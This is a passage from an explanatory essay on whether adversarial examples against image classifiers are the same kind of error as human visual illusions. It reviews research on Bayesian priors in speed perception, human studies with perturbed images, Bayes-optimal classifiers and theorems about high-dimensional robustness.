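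If these accounts are right, the illusions they cover are still the best available guesses, but for a different reason from the one in premise 2. The observer's perception is biased away from what is usual, so the prior does not drive these errors. The errors depend on how the nervous system divides a limited number of neurons among possible stimuli, and greater capacity would reduce them even if the prior stayed the same.

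### Does low contrast always make things look slower?

A slow-motion prior implies that lowering a pattern's contrast should never make it look faster. In 1982 Peter Thompson reported that lower contrast did make a striped pattern look faster when more than about eight stripes passed a fixed point each second. Ten years later, Thompson and a colleague failed to reproduce the result and suspected a flaw in the original method. Thompson found the effect again in 2006, at rates that depended on how fine the stripes were.

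Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, tried to settle the matter by testing six people on five days each. Low contrast made gratings look slower in every condition except one person's at the highest speed and lowest contrast, where any reversal was too small to distinguish from chance. The slowing effect weakened with speed when both gratings were fairly faint, but grew stronger with speed when one had very high contrast. A Bayesian model with a single prior for all contrasts cannot produce both trends. Adding an earlier stage, in which contrast distorts the speed measurement itself, reduced the model's remaining squared error by 31%. Critics of the Bayesian account had proposed that stage as an alternative to it.

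The experiment also tested whether the prior adapts. Fast gratings appeared four times as often as slow ones for five days, but this produced no consistent change in the illusion. The same researchers had earlier found that changing people's expectations about speed could alter the direction of motion they saw, so the prior may be adjustable under some conditions.

### The same illusions without a slow world

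Rideaux and Welchman (2020) challenged the slow-motion prior more directly in *But Still It Moves*. They trained a small neural network, MotionNet, on 64,000 short sequences made by sliding patches of photographs in eight directions at eight speeds. Every speed appeared equally often, so the training data did not favor slow motion. The network identified the speed and direction of new sequences about 80% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Like people, it also underestimated the speed of faint gratings and judged faint, thin rhombuses to be moving diagonally.

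The researchers traced the illusion to a regularity in the training images. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright. A slowly moving patch therefore changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one passes over more varied parts of the scene, which raises the overall contrast of the sequence. The network had learned to treat low contrast as a sign of slow motion, through fixed offsets that favoured slow speeds and had more influence when a faint image produced little activity.

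To check this, Rideaux and Welchman trained another network on sequences altered to reverse the link between speed and contrast. This network judged faint gratings to be faster. Networks trained on twice as many slow sequences as fast ones, or twice as many fast as slow, still judged faint gratings to be slower. In these networks, the link between speed and contrast mattered more than how common each speed was.

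To test whether people resemble the network, the researchers made speed uncertain without lowering contrast by using gratings whose speed fluctuated from frame to frame around an unchanged average. If people have a general prior for slow motion, any uncertainty should make a grating look slower. In a test of eight people, faint gratings looked slower, but there was no clear evidence that fluctuating ones did, even though people's answers about them were more variable. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest slowing. But the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, and a general slow-motion prior predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

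People also underestimate the speed of moving dots when many of them move at random. This looks like evidence for the slow-motion prior because contrast is not involved. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* reports that a version of MotionNet does too, simply because it pools the random dots with the others.

Rideaux and Welchman conclude that earlier Bayesian models relied on "the wrong source of prior knowledge", though they allow that a Bayesian model could incorporate the right one. Strictly, the expectation they identify belongs to the likelihood rather than the prior, because it concerns how probable a faint image is at each speed. An observer who expects faint images to move slowly will misjudge a faint grating that drifts quickly across a laboratory screen. In a broad sense this supports premise 2, since the error still comes from an expectation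 that fits natural images. But the correlation between speed and contrast in the training images was only 0.19, and nobody has shown how much average accuracy people gain by relying on it. The slow-motion prior had been the standard explanation for nearly two decades, and the case also shows that a Bayesian model can reproduce an illusion closely and still be wrong about its cause.

### How often people fall short of the best guess

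Whether premise 2 is true also depends on how well people generally use the evidence they have. In some tasks they use it very well. Rahnev and Denison describe a classic experiment in which people judged the height of a rectangle by sight and touch together, and gave each sense close to the ideal weight for its reliability. But their review also describes failures in eight classes of perceptual task, including cases in which people relied too heavily on one sense or did no better with two sources of information than with one.

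The reviewers' own data show one of the simplest failures. Seventeen people each completed four sessions, judging whether a grating leaned clockwise or counterclockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the participant favoured one answer significantly more than chance would explain. Each person's bias was fairly stable across days. In studies of this kind, the group average is usually close to ideal, so it can make individuals look better calibrated than they are. Biases that differ from person to person are hard to attribute to a shared environment, but they are not illusions, since most observers do not share them.

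Rahnev and Denison would drop the question of whether perception is optimal, because the answer depends on what the observer is assumed to know and want. They point out that a person who shuts both eyes and guesses is optimal if only the decision rule counts. Summerfield and Li (2018) agree that the question is badly posed but think that perceptual distortions serve to make coding and computation more efficient.

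For premise 2, the most important of these choices is what to count as evidence. Stocker and Simoncelli treat the noise in their experiment as almost entirely internal to the observer. A good camera pointed at the same screen could have measured the speed of even the faint gratings much more precisely. The slow-motion illusion is therefore a best guess only relative to the human visual system's noisy measurements, which is a fair standard for people because they have no other measurements to use.

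It is less fair to blame a good prior for errors people make because they sensed something and then failed to use it. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found in four experiments that most of the information in people's sensory representations was lost before they made a decision. People can lose information by using the wrong strategy or by carrying out the right one imprecisely, and *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that many earlier studies could not distinguish these causes. In either case, an observer with the same prior who kept the information would make fewer errors, so having that prior does not make the extra errors unavoidable.

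## How adversarial examples differ from illusions

Premise 3 is that AI models' errors are of the same kind as illusions produced by a good prior. Comparing how the two behave can't prove what causes either, but large differences would make a common cause less likely.

### The case that they are different things

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, base their argument on the strict definition of an adversarial example, in which an attacker can start from any correctly classified image, pick any other label in advance, and find a tiny change that produces it. They made ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range.

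No known illusion works on an arbitrary picture. The Kanizsa triangle, for example, needs a particular arrangement of shapes. Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no change as small as 1% could make a person mistake a picture of bananas for a crocodile. They say they would love to be proved wrong, and specify a fair test in which people see the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between the two labels.

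Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that illusions take skill and effort to design, whereas for many images a single step along the gradient (the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest) is enough to make an adversarial example. Borji accepts that human vision has given up a little accuracy on a tiny fraction of images to become very reliable elsewhere, which is roughly what premise 2 claims. But Borji doubts that classifiers have made a similar trade-off, because adversarial examples are everywhere and can cause serious mistakes.

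| Point of comparison | Adversarial examples for standard classifiers | Familiar human illusions |
|---|---|---|
| Can one start from any image? | Almost always | No, each needs a particular arrangement |
| How large is the change? | Often 1% of the range per pixel value or less | Usually the whole picture is designed |
| Can the maker choose the wrong answer? | Yes, any label | Only within narrow limits, such as "slower" |
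| Do observers share the error? | Sometimes, since transfer between networks varies widely | Usually, though its strength differs between people |
| Does it survive a longer look? | The same pixels get the same label, but rotating or shifting the image can weaken the effect | Usually, even after long practice |

Some of these differences may only reflect what experimenters can do. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that the usual search methods don't work on people, whose answers vary from trial to trial and who provide no gradients. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggests that each person may have weaknesses of their own that stay hidden because nobody can run the search on a particular brain. The lack of known adversarial examples for people is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that none exist.

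### The case that both are errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that adversarial examples and illusions are the same phenomenon. An input is out of distribution if it differs from the inputs a system learned from. According to the post, the visual system uses assumptions that normally hold to compress raw signals into a summary made of objects, and an illusion is a stimulus that violates one of those assumptions. Correcting every such error would also remove some abilities, such as seeing depth in an autostereogram, a flat printed pattern that appears three-dimensional.

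A commenter raised three objections:

- Attackers can make a classifier give almost any wrong answer, but illusions produce a small set of errors that are easy to interpret.
- Most illusions are easy to notice, while some adversarial images are very hard to detect.
- Each time researchers deal with one class of adversarial images, they seem to find another that is slightly harder, whereas illusions seem easier to list.

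The post's author replied that very specific changes tend to work on only one model, and perhaps only on one brain, so we wouldn't expect to know many that affect people in general. People can also move around a picture, which spoils many delicate effects. The author suggested that an illusion is strong when the assumption behind it has been reliable. In a well-known picture of a checkerboard, two identical grey squares look different because one seems to lie in a shadow. In a real scene, it would be right to conclude that the squares were different shades.

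This reply explains why people share the checkerboard illusion, but not why an attacker can change a classifier's answer from "banana" to any label. The category is also too broad to support premise 3, because it includes failures that good priors don't cause. For example, the learner that can only fit straight lines also fails on unfamiliar parts of a curve.

### An automatic search for illusions

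Borji's point about skill and effort is less convincing if a computer can design illusions too. In *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an adversarial search against small Bayesian models of human vision instead of neural networks.

The paper introduces the method with a thermometer. Suppose that summer temperatures in a city average 70°F with a standard deviation of 5°, and that the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 2°. If it reads 100°, the best estimate of the true temperature is about 95.9°, because the reading gets a weight of 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86. The search works backwards, repeatedly adjusting the reading until the best estimate is 100°, and arrives at a reading of 104.8°.

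For vision, the researchers modelled coloured erasers under a single light. Under the model's prior, the light was most likely to be an ordinary daylight colour, and all eraser colours were equally likely. The researchers searched for scenes in which the model's best guess about the erasers was as far as possible from their true colours. Most of 30 searches ended in one of three families of images, and they chose two examples from each. They recruited 60 people and kept the answers of the 35 who passed attention checks. People reported similar colours for control images, but the hues they reported for the six chosen images varied widely.

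The researchers were trying to recreate the effect of "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that about a third of viewers see as white and gold. They had expected viewers to disagree, because people differ in what they assume about lighting. These images therefore only partly qualify as illusions, if an illusion is an error that most observers share.

The same method produced pictures in which two tables that are far apart appear stacked, and faces whose expression seems to change when they are lit from the opposite side. About 10 of 100 searches for such faces gave results that the researchers themselves found compelling, and the best three still worked when 3D-printed and lit with a flashlight. Searches failed most often because the model classified expressions in strange lighting more accurately than people do.

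An observer with a sensible prior can therefore be vulnerable to an automatic search, so the ease of attacking a classifier does not prove that it is badly made. But this search chose misleading lights, colours and shapes rather than making tiny changes to an otherwise clear picture. In the thermometer example, where one number is measured once, the prior dampens any change in the reading. In an adversarial example, by contrast, changing each pixel value by 1% can replace a correct label with an unrelated one.

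### Small changes and human choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested small changes to images on people. They designed each image to mislead ten classifiers, and added a stage before each one to imitate the blur of peripheral vision. They hoped that changes that worked on so many networks would also work on people. In the main test, they changed pixel values by up to 32 on the usual 0–255 scale, enough to notice but not enough to hide the object.

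Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the photographs, which preserved the changes' size and texture but almost eliminated their effect on classifiers. People made more mistakes with the upright changes. In another condition, the changes were slightly larger, up to 40 levels, and neither label was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance for all three pairs of labels, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

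Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate the upright changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. When they repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright changes and 8.9% with control changes. They suspect the upright changes sometimes covered useful parts of the picture.

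Critics see little resemblance between this effect in people and adversarial examples in machines. Wichmann and Geirhos note that people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered images, and that the labels came in similar pairs, such as spider and snake. The experiment does not show that altering an image could make people mistake bananas for a crocodile. Borji considers the effects small and wants further controls for ordinary distortions such as blur.

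Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with about 390 people, using much smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, the photograph did not show that object. For example, a person might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one picture toward "cat" and the other toward a different label.

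When the changes were at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the picture altered toward the named object 52% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of change, up to 16 levels, the average human bias in the three experiments was roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

A two-point shift in a forced choice does not refute the crocodile conjecture, even though a change of 2 levels is within its 1% limit. Participants did not mistake the omelette for a cat, and others who had to name the object in a single altered picture made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. It seems that the changes contain weak evidence, which people notice only when nothing else distinguishes two pictures. A sound observer would treat weak evidence this way. The networks err by letting it override the strong evidence in the rest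 of the image.

Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can also often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. This suggests that people and machines can use some of the same image features, but predicting a machine's mistake is not the same as making it.

### Larger changes that alter what people see

The images that affect people most are made with networks that have had adversarial training, which means learning from deliberately altered images paired with their correct labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. They used each network to alter photographs and showed the results, for 200 milliseconds at a time, to 119 people, who then chose among nine animal categories.

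The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the difference in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, and most of the experiments allowed changes of up to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by about 7.7% of its range, nearly eight times the limit in the crocodile conjecture.

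Changes designed with the standard network had very little effect on people. With the most effective robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The method also succeeded 55% of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people stopped reporting the original animal. The changes typically had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect comparable robust networks.

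These images resemble adversarial examples more closely than any familiar illusion does, because almost any photograph can be altered to lead people to a chosen answer. But those answers may not be errors. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original photograph's label. If most people see a dog in the altered picture, though, it may have become a picture of a dog, just as enough brushstrokes can turn a painting of one animal into a painting of another.

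If an adversarial example must leave a person's answer unchanged, adversarial examples for people are impossible by definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake. They treat the object people see with unlimited time as the correct answer, but concede that nobody could use this standard to show that people with unlimited time are mistaken.

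Some of a robust model's recorded failures on adversarial tests may be reasonable answers to a picture that has really changed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a robust system in which no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels out of 255. Benchmarks assume that changes this small never alter what a person sees, but the successful ones "not infrequently" affected people in a similar way to the system.

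In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the contrast between the networks is more informative for premise 3 than the size of the effect. At the same size limit, the standard network's changes to images barely affected people, while the robust network's changes greatly altered what they saw. Standard networks therefore seem to rely heavily on patterns that people mostly ignore. We would expect this if these networks lack some constraint that human vision has, such as the assumption that near-identical images show the same thing.

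### Where people and robust networks still disagree

Even robust networks do not categorise pictures the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

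The majority answer of the other nine people predicted an individual's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Exactly one of the two classifiers used for each picture matched each answer, so the four scores had to average about 50%, and that average doesn't show how well the classifiers predict people. The individual scores do show that people did not consistently side with any of the four.

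A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted standard attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest did. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers near its training images but gives little guidance about pictures further away, which people still tend to agree about.

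People disagree about some pictures that are borderline for a network. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that networks placed between two numbers, such as 3 and 7. They analysed 116,715 judgements from 246 people. For about 80% of the images, nearly all the answers were one or both of the intended digits, and people disagreed noticeably about more than half of the images. But an ambiguous digit contains weak evidence, like the ellipse that might be a leaning circle, so even an observer with the best possible prior would be uncertain. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's was only 0.08 at first, but rose to 0.74 after training on human answers.

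### Illusions in networks trained on images and video

Some networks reproduce human visual illusions without being trained to. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained networks to remove noise, sharpen blurred photographs or correct for coloured light. The networks' outputs differed from the true pixel values in the same direction as human perception does. The researchers regard this as a by-product of learning those basic tasks. These networks output images, so they could not be repeating what people have written about famous illusions, as a vision-language model might.

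The resemblance is only partial, and in the first study it varied with the network's architecture and the size of the pattern. The same group's follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), confirmed the effect for brightness and colour illusions in more complex settings, but found that the networks' illusions might differ significantly in nature from people's. Other researchers report similar overlaps in networks trained to classify photographs. *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid* (2019) describes one for a grid in which people see dark spots flicker at the crossings. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) also cites work by Ari Benjamin and colleagues on illusions that people and networks share.

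The best-known motion example is the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture of repeating light and dark shapes that seems to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, found that a network trained to predict video frames also predicted motion in the still picture. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, tested such networks on 1,500 images and found that they clearly separated a group of motion illusions from other pictures. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) reports that researchers have used predictive networks to design new illusions. However, *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) disputes how reliably these networks show the effect.

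Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduced the rotating snakes illusion without any learning. Their model combines standard motion detectors whose response levels off when the signal is strong. It also predicts that the motion will reverse at certain shades of grey, as people had reported. A network might acquire a similar limitation during training without having learned any expectation about the world, so illusions shared by people and networks don't show that the statistics of the natural world cause them in both.

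The most direct way to test whether an illusion comes from the statistics of the training data is to change those statistics and see whether the illusion changes too. Rideaux and Welchman did this for the apparent speed of faint patterns, and the illusion reversed. For tiny adversarial changes, the evidence is less direct. Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial changes generated with two very different network architectures slightly biased people's choices, which they attribute to subtle statistics of natural images that affect both people and networks. If they are right, the statistics of natural images help explain both illusions and adversarial errors. But those statistics would then affect networks much more strongly than people, and the shared source cannot explain why such weak evidence decides a network's answer.

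## Whether the best possible classifier can be fooled

The most direct test of premise 3 is to attack the Bayes-optimal classifier, which researchers can compute if they know exactly how probable every image is under each label. If tiny changes fool both this classifier and a trained network, the network's vulnerability may be a consequence of good inference. If they fool only the network, it has learned a worse rule than the data allow, and premise 3 is false for those data.

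Richardson and Weiss (2021) carried out this test in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. Weiss had earlier explained motion illusions as the best guesses of an ideal observer, but the errors of neural networks were harder to explain this way.

### Faces with a known best answer

Nobody knows the true distribution of real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss made images from distributions of their own. They took labelled pictures of faces or handwritten digits and fitted a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and not smiling. In the model, the images in a class lie close to a curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and many nearly flat patches cover that surface. Each patch is a normal distribution that is wide in a few directions along the surface and very thin in all the others. They then drew new images from the fitted models to create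 12 tasks with faces and three with digits.

The two classes in each task are equally common, so the Bayes-optimal rule is to choose the class whose model assigns the image the higher probability. Its accuracy was close to 100% in every task.

Whether this rule is also robust depends on the shapes of the classes. Suppose each class is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are 10 units apart. The optimal boundary lies halfway between them, about 5 units from most images. Adding dimensions does not bring it closer, because only an image's position along the line between the centres affects the answer. Richardson and Weiss prove that when the clouds are narrow compared with the distance between them, almost no image can be pushed across the boundary by a change smaller than half that distance. A second theorem extends this to curved surfaces. If the patches in both classes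 have matching widths and are all equally thin, the safe distance is half the smallest gap between the surfaces.

The best possible classifier becomes fragile when one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. For example, both classes might have a mean of 0 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class A and 1 for class B. The two are equally probable at about 0.03 on either side of 0, so the best rule is to answer A inside that range and B outside it. This is right about 98.7% of the time, and no other rule based on that measurement does better. But changing the measurement by about 0.03 is enough to make the rule answer B for almost any member of A. B is still the better guess at that distance, because members of A hardly ever fall that far from 0. Richardson and Weiss prove that as the thinner class gets thinner, almost all of its images come arbitrarily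 close to the boundary, again in any number of dimensions.

A defender of premise 3 needs an expectation that makes a correct observer more sensitive to tiny changes, and the thin class provides one. An observer who rightly expects a class to be extremely uniform in some respect should take a small deviation as strong evidence that an object doesn't belong to it. In Bayesian terms, this expectation is part of the likelihood.

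Richardson and Weiss confirmed the difference on their synthetic faces. By the measure of size that Gaziv and colleagues used, changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 clearly altered the face. When Richardson and Weiss added one very broad patch to the models of male and female faces, an average change of 0.9 fooled the optimal classifier. In the symmetric version, where all patches were equally thin, fooling it took an average change of 3.3.

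### What the networks learned instead

They then trained convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on the symmetric sets. In all 15 tasks the network was accurate but fragile, although the optimal classifier was robust. The table shows the results for "smiling".

| Classifier | Average change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 2.23 |
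| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The linear version allows only flat boundaries, but the kernel version, which compares each image with stored training examples, allows curved ones.

Making the network wider or deeper did not help, nor did training it on up to a million images. The kernel machine learned a fairly robust rule from the same images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the network's failure. Richardson and Weiss found the same weakness in a much simpler task, in which each class consisted of noisy copies of one photograph of a face. The best boundary for that task is a flat plane midway between the two faces, but the network still learned a fragile rule.

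For these tasks, premise 3 is false. The optimal rule is at least as accurate as the network and resists the changes that fooled it, so the network's accuracy did not require these errors. They must come from how the network learned.

### From synthetic faces to photographs

Real classes might not be symmetric, whereas Richardson and Weiss deliberately made the patches equally thin. Their samples are also blurrier than the original photographs. They reply that many practical systems, such as those that analyse surveillance video, have to work with blurry images. But blur is a more serious limitation here than they suggest, because it removes fine texture, an obvious place to look for patterns that predict a label and that a tiny change can reverse. The synthetic faces may therefore lack what would make the optimal classifier fragile on real ones, although they do show that a network can be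 fragile without fine texture.

Richardson and Weiss also trained classifiers on real photographs, using five face tasks and ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Again the kernel machine was much harder to fool than the network, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy on ordinary images was on average 7% lower. They searched only minimally for good settings, so a better-tuned kernel machine might close the gap. The network may have learned a needlessly fragile rule, or it may have gained accuracy from fragile patterns that the kernel machine missed. Nobody can compute the optimal classifier for real photographs to find out which.

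### A world in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean η × y, where η is small.

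Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. One weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by 0.06. That change is small compared with the features' natural variation, but it moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.87% of the time. The same change cannot turn a strong feature of 1 into −1.

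Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the adversary can change each feature by at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This is because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must get at least 80% of that 5% right. To do so, it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the strong one. The attack creates the same conflict in inputs whose strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it gets at least 80% of those inputs wrong.

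The Bayes-optimal classifier for this example is at least 99.87% accurate, which limits its robust accuracy to less than 3%. Its errors under attack meet the strict definition of the price of a prior, because removing them would raise average error on ordinary inputs. Whether they are worth removing depends on how common attacks are. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, and it does better overall than the Bayes-optimal one once the adversary alters more than about 5% of inputs.

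*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the adversary in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. In its example, an input labeled +1 has a strong feature that happens to be wrong. Once the adversary reverses the weak feature too, all the evidence points to −1, and a good observer should answer −1. The adversary has in effect changed the input's class rather than disguised it. The model therefore applies to photographs only if they contain weak patterns that a small change can reverse while the object remains obvious.

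### Patterns that predict real labels

Ilyas and colleagues found such patterns with an experiment. They took a training image, such as a dog, picked another label, such as "cat", and made a tiny change to the image that made a standard network classify it as a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat" and repeated this for the rest of the training set. To a person, the new set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

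With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, it classified 87.9% correctly. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently matched the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained in the normal way reached 95.3% and 96.6%.

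The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to label unaltered photographs. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

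The experiment is the best evidence from real images for premise 3, but it does not establish the premise because it shows only that non-robust features are enough for moderate accuracy. For vulnerability to be an unavoidable result of a good prior, those features would also have to be necessary for the highest accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which such features appear, yet a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds that classifier, but standard training does not.

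They also suggest viewing adversarial training as a way to impose a prior on the features a model learns. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' explanation that fragile networks lack a prior that people have.

### Real features or artefacts?

A pattern can predict labels without being part of the world in the way that ears and tails are. Buckner, who suggested that non-robust features may resemble lens flares, gives another example of a useful artefact. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the sum overshoots the true value near a sudden jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but the sum gives the wrong height for the signal there.

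However, a pattern that people cannot see may still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner suggests investigating non-robust features by, for example, working out which design choices produce them, checking whether very different learning methods find the same ones, and testing whether they help people intervene in the world. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is a weak form of the second test, because most of those networks learn in similar ways.

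*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just how to predict labels.

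Some adversarial examples do not use shared patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights, then showed them images that fooled the original. If the copies' combined answer changed about as much as it would between two real images of different classes, the attack had used features the copies shared. If it hardly changed, they counted the image as an adversarial bug, specific to one set of weights.

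The proportions depended on the size of the attack. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255, about 64% of the successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network moved the copies' answer by less than a tenth of the difference between real classes. At 3 levels the figure was about 40%, and at 8 levels, a common size in robustness tests, it was 0.2%.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial images reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Networks trained on images designed not to fool the copies reached 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing. Slight rotations, crops and other random alterations restored the original label for about 86% of these images, but for fewer than 5% of the ordinary adversarial ones.

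Bugs of this kind are very hard to reconcile with premise 3, because a blind spot that a network's copies lack does not help it on ordinary images. They also do not disappear when larger changes are allowed. The researchers could still make them at 16 levels by searching for them specifically, whereas a normal attack at that size finds shared features first. The test does not show whether the shared features are real, because copies with the same design and training data would share an artefact too.

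### Theorems about high-dimensional space

Geometric arguments for inevitability make no reference to features. Ali Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove their simplest result for inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different answer, with a probability of at least

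1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the highest density the class reaches anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly. With n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.1, the exponential term is about 0.0000002. If V is 1, almost every member of the class is within 0.1 of a point that the classifier puts in another class, although two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.6 apart.

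The bound depends heavily on V. If the class fills only one ten-millionth of the sphere, V is 10 million, and the formula gives a lower bound of −0.34 on the probability, which is uninformative. Real classes probably fill far less than that, since random pixel values almost never look like a dog. Shafahi and colleagues state this limitation and call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and how changes are measured.

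*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the robustness of every possible classifier is limited if a smooth process generates the data. Such a process might turn a list of random numbers into an image, so that small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the image. Changing the numbers gradually can then turn a cat into a dog, passing through every stage in between. If every stage must be labeled as one animal or the other, the classes can't have between them the gap that a robust classifier needs.

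In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also released as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points they drew on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

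Their theorem shows why such rare errors can be so close. If a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most proportional to Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. Φ⁻¹(p) grows very slowly as p approaches 1, so even a large cut in the error rate raises the limit on this distance only slightly.

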